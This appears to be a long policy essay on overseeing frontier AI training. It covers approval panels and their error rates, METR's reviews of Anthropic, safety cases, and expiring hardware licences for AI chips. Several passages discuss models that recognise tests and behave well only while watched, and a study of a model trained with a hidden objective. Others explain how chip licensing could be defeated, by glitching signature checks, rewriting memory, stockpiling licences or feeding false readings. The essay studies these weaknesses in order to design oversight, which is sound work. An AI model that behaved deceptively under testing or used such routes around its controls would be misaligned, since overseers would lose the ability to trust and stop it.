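| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41.0% | 5.0% |

On these assumptions, 4-of-5 approves about half as many bad runs as 3-of-3 and blocks less than a third as many good ones. It also needs two more competent reviewers, who may be hard to find.

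The best rule depends on how common bad runs are and how much harm they do. If 2 requests in 100 are bad, going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 approval would block about 440 more good runs for each additional bad run it stopped. Requiring unanimity is justified if one bad run does more than 440 times the harm of one wrongful refusal. A run that could help someone start a pandemic plainly meets that threshold, but one that might produce slightly better phishing emails probably doesn't.

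A wrongful refusal usually only delays the developer, who can revise the plan and apply again. But every new application also gives a bad run another chance of approval. If a panel that needs two of three votes judged the same bad plan afresh five times, the chance of at least one approval would rise from 2.8% to 13.2%. The rules should therefore require developers to disclose earlier refusals and say what they have changed.

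Releasing compute in instalments has the opposite effect. A good run that needs five approvals would be wrongly refused at least once 13.2% of the time under 2-of-3, and 79% of the time under 3-of-3. A sensible compromise might be to require four of five signatures to start a run and three of five for each later instalment, unless a test has found something new.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

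The formulas assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. That is optimistic when they read the same plan and test results. They might also use the same AI model to summarise a long filing, and would then share its errors and omissions.

Suppose that 5% of bad runs fool every reviewer, for example because the smaller model behaved well only when someone was testing it, and that reviewers judge the other 95% independently. The share of bad runs approved is then 5% plus 0.95 times the share approved under full independence. For 3-of-3, wrong approvals rise from 0.1% to 5.1%. As the table's last column shows, requiring five unanimous reviewers instead of three barely reduces wrong approvals, but it raises wrongful blocks from 27.1% to 41.0%. However many reviewers are added, they would still approve at least 5% of bad runs.

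Giving reviewers better evidence helps more than requiring more approvals. If one of the three reviewers ran new tests that exposed half of those deceptive cases, wrong approvals under 3-of-3 would fall to about 2.6%. So the reviewers should do different jobs. One could test the model directly with methods the developer has never seen, while another inspects the data and a third looks for mistakes in the safety argument. This works only if a reviewer who finds a serious problem can stop the run. Under 2-of-3, the other two could outvote the only person who had seen the evidence, unless the rules made them look at it first.

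Software engineers have the same worry. *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* proposes using several independent methods to check transactions on systems built on the Ethereum blockchain. It warns that shared code could put the same bug into more than one method, and that an attacker who finds a flaw in one could keep it secret until a flaw turns up in another. A developer that applies several times a year could likewise learn, one reviewer at a time, what each one misses. Rotating the reviewers would make this harder.

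### One weekly signature for every AI chip

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has proposed a much blunter use of joint signatures. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) describes a global "soft pause" that could cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for dangerous AI. Buterin would use it only if making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes proved too weak.

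Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would not name any device, so the same set would work everywhere. The scheme could also require the bodies to publish a proof of the signatures on a blockchain. There would then be no practical way to keep one machine running without keeping all the others running too.

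Buterin wants this all-or-nothing rule because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety laws. Exempting consumer devices would keep spy chips and forced shutdown switches out of laptops, and the need to collect signatures every week should discourage anyone from extending the scheme to those devices. The scheme would burden developers little until someone uses the button.

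Because the signatures apply to everyone equally, they don't approve or reject any particular run. If one developer is reckless, the three bodies can stop everyone or no one. The scheme is therefore a kill switch under joint control, and it could not replace the review of individual requests. The newsletter *AI #99*, from the same month, disputes the premise, arguing that militaries are not the central threat and are unlikely to train their own frontier models soon. If it is right, a mechanism that can single out one company is more useful.

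Unanimity also makes the system fragile. Suppose each of the three bodies fails to deliver its signature in 1% of weeks, because of a computer fault, a budget dispute or a strike. Over a year, there is a 79% chance that at least one signature will be missing in some week (1 − 0.99^156), which would stop the world's industrial AI hardware by accident. Even at a 0.1% failure rate, the chance is 14%. With the 1% failure rate, a 2-of-3 rule would reduce the chance of an accidental shutdown to about 1.5% a year. But two bodies could then keep the chips running over the objection of the third, which is a serious drawback because Buterin wants at least one body without military ties to have a say.

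The most common political objection is that nobody could make the major powers comply. Coinlive quotes a user who called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025) reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin again argued for building the emergency button instead of slowing AI immediately. Buterin also concedes that the pause would be a stopgap, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

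### Deadlines, silence and overrides

A reviewer who never answers can block a run without giving a reason, so an approval rule needs a deadline and must say what silence means. Suppose each of three reviewers misses the deadline 20% of the time, whether the run is good or bad, and otherwise has the same 10% error rate. Two signatures are needed:

- If silence counts as refusal, the rule blocks 19.1% of good runs and approves 1.8% of bad ones.
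- If silence counts as approval, it approves 19.1% of bad runs and blocks 1.8% of good ones.

When a reviewer doesn't respond, refusal is the safer default for frontier runs, because a delayed run can start later, but a dangerous one may be impossible to undo. A dead-man's switch works the same way, stopping a machine when its operator stops responding. Counting silence as approval would require a computer to sign for absent reviewers, and whoever controlled that computer could approve any run.

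The developer still needs protection from slow reviewers, so each reviewer could have a deputy. If the deputies also missed 20% of their deadlines, both people would be silent only 4% of the time, and the share of good runs blocked would fall from 19.1% to 5.0%. If absent reviewers were instead ignored and a majority of those who answered could approve a run, two silent reviewers out of five would turn a 3-of-5 rule into 2-of-3, and wrong approvals would rise from 0.9% to 2.8%. Someone who wanted a bad run to pass would also have a reason to keep the strictest reviewers away.

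Missing a deadline is more expensive once a run has started. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a halt loses little work, but 50,000 idle H100s cost about $4 million a day at the median rental price of August 2026. Reviewers could avoid most accidental halts by deciding on each instalment a week before the previous one runs out.

Stopping a run in an emergency should take fewer reviewers than approving one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three reviewers have to refuse the next instalment before the run ends, which is too slow if one of them has just seen the model attack another company's computers. The rules could let any one reviewer suspend a run for 72 hours while the others look at the evidence. To discourage abuse, a reviewer might lose the right to suspend that run again if the others reject the suspension.

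An override that releases compute is more dangerous. It has legitimate uses, such as training a model to find software flaws during a cyberattack that has also cut off the reviewers. But if a single official can release a run, that official's mistakes add to the reviewers' mistakes. If the official would wrongly release 1% of bad runs, the error rate of a 3-of-3 rule rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

*A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* addresses a similar problem by limiting when a security council can act quickly. Changes normally wait 30 days, but the council could be allowed to make one immediately in specific cases, such as when a proof system provably contradicts itself. An emergency over a training run will rarely come with evidence that clear. A safer override would require two officials from different institutions, release perhaps a day's compute at a time, and automatically notify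 every reviewer so that they could withhold permission for the next day.

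## How well human reviewers judge the requests

The 10% error rate used in the voting calculations was an assumption. Nobody has measured how often expert reviewers would approve a dangerous training run, because nobody has operated such a scheme. The available evidence comes from people who approve the actions of AI agents, from doctors and pollution auditors, and from one nonprofit's reviews of an AI company.

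### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. The company worries about approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

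A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are approving requests without checking them, since most requests may deserve approval. Suppose 2% of requests are bad. If a reviewer approves 93% of requests at random, about 2% of the approved ones will be bad. A reviewer who approves 98% of good requests and half of bad ones has a higher approval rate, 97%, but cuts the bad share to about 1%. The experienced users in Anthropic's data also interrupted the agent more often than beginners, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some had probably stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble instead.

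People also overlook problems they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

These findings transfer only partly to frontier training. A coding agent may ask for permission many times an hour, while a panel might see 20 large requests a year and spend weeks on each. Fatigue is a bigger danger for rules that require frequent signatures, such as approval for every job an agent starts. The rarity of harmful requests is a problem even for a slow panel, because reviewers who have approved 50 harmless runs will tend to expect the next to be harmless too. But results from quick visual searches don't reliably predict how large this effect would be in a month-long review.

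### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists assessed 82% of the scans correctly when the supplied rating was right, but only 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

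Training people about AI may not be enough to stop them from relying on its wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. They scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the other half.

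Reviewers of a training run would be tempted to rely on an AI's opinion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, is 186 pages long and includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the report's misalignment risk assessment. Anyone who reads Claude's review first may find it hard to form their own opinion. A simple precaution is to require reviewers to record a provisional judgement before they see any AI-written summary or recommendation.

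The older argument against relying on human approval comes from the technology policy scholar Ben Green. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight they require. Green argues that such policies can do harm, because human approval makes a faulty system seem legitimate and shifts the blame to the person who approved it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

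Most of Green's examples involve an official who follows or overrides an algorithm case by case. A panel that decides whether a model should exist is closer to the institutional review Green prefers. The demand for evidence still applies, so the panel should have to show that it can catch bad plans before anyone relies on its signatures.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has come closest to doing this job. On 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review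 relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public report alone.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

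Anthropic lists several reasons for such doubt among its report's limitations. Its models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and some may misbehave only in situations that are hard to find. Test recognition was also the main point of disagreement in METR's (2026) March review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage.

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 2.3%. If a dangerous model recognises most tests and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to only 8.6%.

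Reviewers who rely on a developer's account also miss what the developer missed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. The disclosure changed the company's past assessment of chemical and biological risks. An outside reviewer could hardly have found the gap by reading the company's earlier reports.

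Even so, outsiders do catch mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that its argument left out the danger from AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate.

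METR had far more access for an assessment it published in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks METR saw internal training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

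The public can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate because publishing the evidence could worsen the race that reviewers are supposed to slow. An approval scheme could instead give the full evidence to several reviewers bound to secrecy, so that they could at least check one another.

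### What independence requires

The best evidence on how pay affects reviewers' judgment comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and their factories polluted less.

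The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. The lesson about incentives should transfer well, because AI auditors also have reason to please whoever hires them. The rechecks transfer less well, because a second auditor can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure misalignment.

AI evaluation still resembles the old Gujarat system. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators in the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic says that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a fund that none of them controls, could create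 such a source.

Reviewers also need a secure appointment. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. METR's willingness to publish criticism is evidence that it is not merely a friendly reviewer. But none of its critical reviews could stop a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and reviewers with that power would face much more pressure.

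In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Сизов (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that under the new terms Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The access is comparable, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose to end the arrangement.

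A controlled study suggests that access to a model's weights and training data matters when reviewers assess it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Four teams is a tiny sample, and they knew they were investigating a suspicious model, which real reviewers would not. Still, a panel that has to rely on conversations with a model is probably too poorly informed to approve its successor.

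Access is of little use without technical staff. Commenting on METR's access to Anthropic's internal AI tools, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that there are hardly any qualified private auditors, and that the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier developers. One draft bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects the main constraint to be hiring experts, since AI companies can pay them much more.

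Many of those experts will have worked for the companies they assess, so Khan recommends recusal rules and waiting periods before they move between government and those companies. Understaffing would matter even more under a June 2026 OpenAI proposal, which Khan criticises for letting a company release its model whenever government evaluators ran out of time.

### Judging a model before it exists

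All of METR's reviews concerned models that developers had already trained, and it still struggled to find the limits of their abilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

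Reviewers of a proposed training run would have to answer the same question about a model that nobody can test yet. They could extrapolate from a smaller model, but Anthropic warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

METR also relied on hindsight in its May review. It said that on the original evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about research automation. It agreed only because later tests, and the lack of public reports of such automation, suggested that the model was not capable enough. An approval panel with only the original evidence would have had a good reason to refuse, but refusing would probably have been a mistake.

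Reviewers can still be uncertain when a company has set warning thresholds. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If experts with unusual access can't tell whether a finished model has crossed a threshold, a panel can't predict with much confidence whether a planned one will.

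Reviewers can check in advance whether the developer has secured the weights, tested its monitoring and rehearsed a shutdown. A panel might therefore approve a run whose outcome it can't predict, provided the safeguards would be adequate for a model considerably more capable than the developer expects.

### Approving a run in stages

The most practical solution to the forecasting problem is to release compute in instalments and test a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) before each new instalment, so that each forecast covers less training.

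How well reviewers can judge a request depends heavily on timing. In the earlier example, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 H100s is released in five equal instalments of about 17 days. If tests take a week and reviewers must decide a week before each instalment runs out, the checkpoint they tested is two weeks old by the end of the instalment, and the chips have added 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP since. The table compares this with a rule that pauses training at the end of each instalment while reviewers test the latest checkpoint. The growth figures are the model's total compute at the end of the next instalment divided by the compute of the version that reviewers tested.

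| Instalment to approve | Total compute at its end | Growth without a pause | Growth with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10.3 times | 2 times |
| Third | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Fourth | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8 times | 1.33 times |
| Fifth | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |

Without a pause, reviewers have hardly more information for the second approval than a forecast from a separate model a tenth of the size would give them. Leaving the chips idle for four one-week pauses would cost about $114 million at the median rental price, nearly a third of the cost of the run. A single one-week pause before the second instalment would cost $28 million and eliminate the largest jump. The developer could recover some of the cost by using the chips for other approved work.

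A checkpoint can still mislead reviewers. Developers often leave much of the reinforcement learning until late in training, so an early checkpoint may lack abilities that the finished model will have. Reviewers could ask for a copy that has briefly had this training. They should also require a separate approval before the main reinforcement learning begins, even if that stage uses little compute.

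### Safety cases and random audits

Reviewers can also shift the burden of proof to the developer by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to set out each claim, and reviewers can refuse the request if the evidence for any claim is weak. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades.

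The easiest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and METR's October conclusion rested mainly on this argument. Larger runs are meant to produce more capable models, so the argument becomes weaker with every request. Developers will eventually have to show that their safeguards would contain a dangerous model or that the model is trustworthy, and METR found the evidence for both much less convincing.

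Preparing and reviewing a safety case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards. The people who prepared and checked it had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record. People reviewing compute requests could easily make the same assumption about a developer whose last ten models caused no disaster. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue for refusing a request.

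Inspectors could test the developer by checking a random sample of training records against the approved plan, much as the Gujarat researchers rechecked pollution readings. They could test the panel by slipping fake requests with known flaws into its workload and counting how many it approves.

Testing the panel with fake flawed requests is hard because there are so few frontier runs. Even if the panel caught all 30 fakes in a trial, a regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 10% of such requests. If five developers each filed four requests a year, the 30 fakes would also outnumber the year's 20 real ones. A regulator could get more data by having reviewers practise on small models with deliberately hidden flaws, although reviewers who find those flaws might still miss them in a frontier model that is better at hiding them.

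## Chips that need a fresh licence to keep running

If reviewers refuse a run's next instalment, someone still has to make the chips stop. A "stop" command is unreliable because the owner can block it, disconnect the building from the internet or put the chips in a shielded room. The authority also may not know where smuggled chips are. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable kind of remote off-switch is an expiring licence, which works as a dead-man's switch because the chips stop unless it is renewed.

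### What the chip checks

A licence is a small file that a dishonest owner could edit, copy or reuse, so the exchange between the chip and the authority has to guard against all three.

In the exchange described earlier, the chip sends out a random one-time number, called a nonce, and receives a signed licence for that number. The chip then adds to an allowance, which it uses up as it works. In Petrie's design, the nonce has 128 bits, giving about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chip will almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

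The chip rejects an edited licence because the signature no longer matches. It also rejects last week's licence, or one made for another chip, because the number in the licence doesn't match the one it generated this time. Restarting the chip doesn't help, because that resets its allowance to zero. Taking it apart doesn't help either, because the only key inside is the public one that the manufacturer wired in.

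An owner could request ten one-week licences in a row and build up ten weeks of work, so the chip needs a cap on the allowance it can store. A random number also doesn't show which chip produced it, so a licensed customer could get permission for smuggled chips by submitting their numbers as if they came from its own chips. The authority could limit each customer to the number of chips it has registered. It could also require each chip to sign its request with its own private key, but attackers could then try to extract the key.

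None of this requires an internet connection, which is why researchers call the idea "offline licensing". Someone could carry the files in and out on a memory stick. For isolated data centres that need frequent licences, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. But a diode that only lets data in would stop the chips from sending out their random numbers. The alternative is to give each licence a serial number and have the chip accept only licences numbered higher than the last one it used. The authority can then send licences without a request, but the owner can save them up.

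### How long a refused chip keeps running

A chip's run-on time after a refusal is easy to calculate:

run-on time = remaining allowance ÷ rate of use

Suppose 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, are training a model and doing useful work at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If every chip has just received a week's allowance when the authority refuses further permission, they can run for another 604,800 seconds and perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 2.4 times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so the developer could train such a model from scratch after the refusal.

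| Allowance on each chip | Compute after refusal | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.4% |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 times |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 31 times |

These are worst cases. If the chips received their licences at different times during the week, they would have half a week left on average, and could still perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same cluster could instead run a finished model in its last week. At 40% utilisation, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples could generate about 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as its developer trained it on.

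A regulator can also start from a compute limit and work out how long a licence should last. To allow no more than 10^24 FLOP after a refusal, it would have to license this cluster for only about seven hours at a time, while a cluster of 1,000 chips could have 29 days. A single licence length would therefore be too long for the biggest clusters or needlessly short for small ones, and shorter licences make an outage at the licensing service more harmful.

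The result also depends on what the chip counts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers. If the chip counts operations, an owner who slows it down can run it for longer but gets no extra computation. If it counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, the owner can get more computation from the same allowance by using the chip more efficiently. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would give a quarter more computation.

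Petrie and Aarne also warn that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up their allowance. An operator that expected to be refused a new licence could then choose when to use the saved allowance. Licences that expire on a fixed date would prevent this, but each chip would need a clock that its owner can't change.

### The 2024 proposals

Two reports from January 2024 developed the idea. Researchers at RAND proposed offline licensing for AI chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, their version would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. They compared it with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features already on a processor. If the 100,000 chips in the example fell to 1% of their performance, they would do the work of 1,000 and take 289 days to reach the EU threshold. An owner could still finish small jobs, but a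 frontier run would be impractical.

The other report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (the low-level code that controls a device's components) and, where required, a valid operating licence. The main purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working once its licence ran out.

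CNAS argued that leading chips already had much of the technology needed for such licences. iPhones, for example, use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps. But companies had not generally designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS therefore recommended introducing licences in stages, first through firmware on exported chips, then by making tampering visible to inspectors, and finally by making the chips tamper-proof.

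The first stage is the quickest because it needs no new hardware. The most ambitious version of the last stage puts a second processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure.

### Licensing in existing firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal design for firmware that a manufacturer could send to chips it has already sold. Each licence specifies one chip, a serial number and how many clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, or nearly a week at a typical H100 speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second.

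1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware and that the version isn't older than the minimum allowed.
2. The firmware looks for a licence with the chip's own identity, an unused serial number and a valid signature from the regulator.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number, adds the cycles to the allowance and lets the chip work normally.
4. At zero, it halts the chip and looks for another licence. Without one, the chip performs no computations.

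For this to work, the chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, reject older firmware that lacks the licence check, and have some permanent memory that the owner can't alter. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has all three features.

This design relies heavily on the chip's manufacturer. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could write firmware without the licence check, and every protected chip would accept it. A flawed firmware release can do similar damage, because owners can keep using it on any chip whose minimum version they haven't raised. The regulator must also keep its own key secret, because a thief could use it to sign unlimited licences.

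Another problem is that owners of chips already in use have to install the update. Petrie suggests using legal orders where possible, and otherwise making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Owners could prove they had installed the update by using attestation, in which a chip signs a report about its own configuration.

Firmware licensing can do little more than switch a chip on or off. It counts cycles but doesn't distinguish a frontier training run from a weather forecast. It can therefore disable stolen chips or stop a known customer, but it can't enforce a limit on one training run.

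A skilled attacker who has the chip could defeat the design. The best-known method is to disturb the chip's power supply just as it checks the firmware's signature. This can make the check wrongly succeed, so the chip loads firmware that doesn't require a licence. The owner might also tamper with the wires that carry the cycle count. Requiring several meters to agree would make this harder. Petrie expects that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That would make them less useful for a frontier run than for a small project.

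Memory may be a more ordinary weakness, because the firmware must record which licences it has used, and an owner can usually rewrite standard flash memory to restore an old record. One-way fuses are safer because nobody can reset them, but Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds available. If it has 100 and uses one for each licence, each licence must last 18 days to cover five years. The 100,000-chip cluster could therefore perform up to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP after being refused a new licence, more than six times the EU threshold. The firmware could avoid the limit on fuses by sending a fresh random number and waiting for a reply, but this would make the system more complicated.

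Owners who stockpile licences can keep a chip running even longer after regulators stop issuing them. Four unused weekly licences, for example, provide an extra month. Petrie proposes that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its previous licences before they issue more.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a much higher standard for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Under that standard, nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently breaking the device. The people who make the rules should also be able to change them without replacing the hardware.

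In Petrie and colleagues' 2025 version, each AI chip shares an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Ideally, this processor sits on the only path for data and instructions to the AI chip, so it can monitor what goes in and out and cut the flow if a licence expires. One candidate is the network card, which already connects the chip to the rest of the data centre and can come from a different company.

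The guarantee processor can encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's connection to the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own. Encrypting its much faster links to neighbouring chips would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%. Putting the processor on the network card is attractive partly because the card handles the least data, but the processor can then monitor what happens inside the chip less directly.

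This arrangement shifts trust from the AI chip, whose design is secret, to a simpler processor that outsiders can inspect. The processor's designers could publish its plans, and auditors could scan randomly chosen processors to check that they match. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the answer that at least two give. Users still have to trust whoever signs software updates, since an update can change the rules and who may approve the next update.

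Besides enforcing an on-off licence, FlexHEG could let the authority cap the compute that goes into a model, restrict which chips work together, or require a particular software version. To make owners adopt a new rule, the authority could put a minimum software version in each licence, so that chips with older software stop at the next renewal. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

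The enclosure is the hardest part to get right. One design surrounds the electronics with a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. Battery-powered sensors can detect this change even when the building has no power. If they detect a break-in, the device can erase its secret keys, or destroy the chip with a surge of voltage or by altering thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne also mention nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

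A cheaper enclosure would only reveal tampering, using seals and cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear material. Seals deter a company that wants to cheat secretly, since breaking them on thousands of chips would be hard to hide. They don't stop an owner who is willing to break the agreement openly, because the chips would still work afterwards. Seals would therefore be enough for checking what a cooperative developer has done, but an enforceable licence needs an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it.

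Cooling and repairs complicate both versions. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to flow through the enclosure or draw the heat out through its wall. An enclosure for a whole rack would be quicker to design than one for each chip, but a technician would have to open it to replace a failed chip. The operator could instead include spare chips in each enclosure and leave failed ones in place.

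Smaller devices give some reason for confidence in sealed hardware. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four security devices on sale had the highest US government rating for tamper resistance, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But those devices protect secret keys and produce far less heat than an AI chip. Researchers had also broken an older IBM model, and Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available. So sealed hardware looks much stronger against a company or a smuggling ring than against a government that seizes a data centre.

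The enclosure also can't correct bad information. If the guarantee processor reads the chip's memory through parts outside its control, an attacker may be able to feed it false readings. The processor can compare those readings with power use and network traffic, so that the attacker has to make several measurements agree. An overly strict check would sometimes stop lawful work, and the developer might have to reveal trade secrets to show that the alarm was false.

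### What exists so far

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete system of either kind. As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated licensing that builds on chips' existing security features as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It placed both FlexHEG and any licensing meant to resist a hostile government in a less mature category, for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

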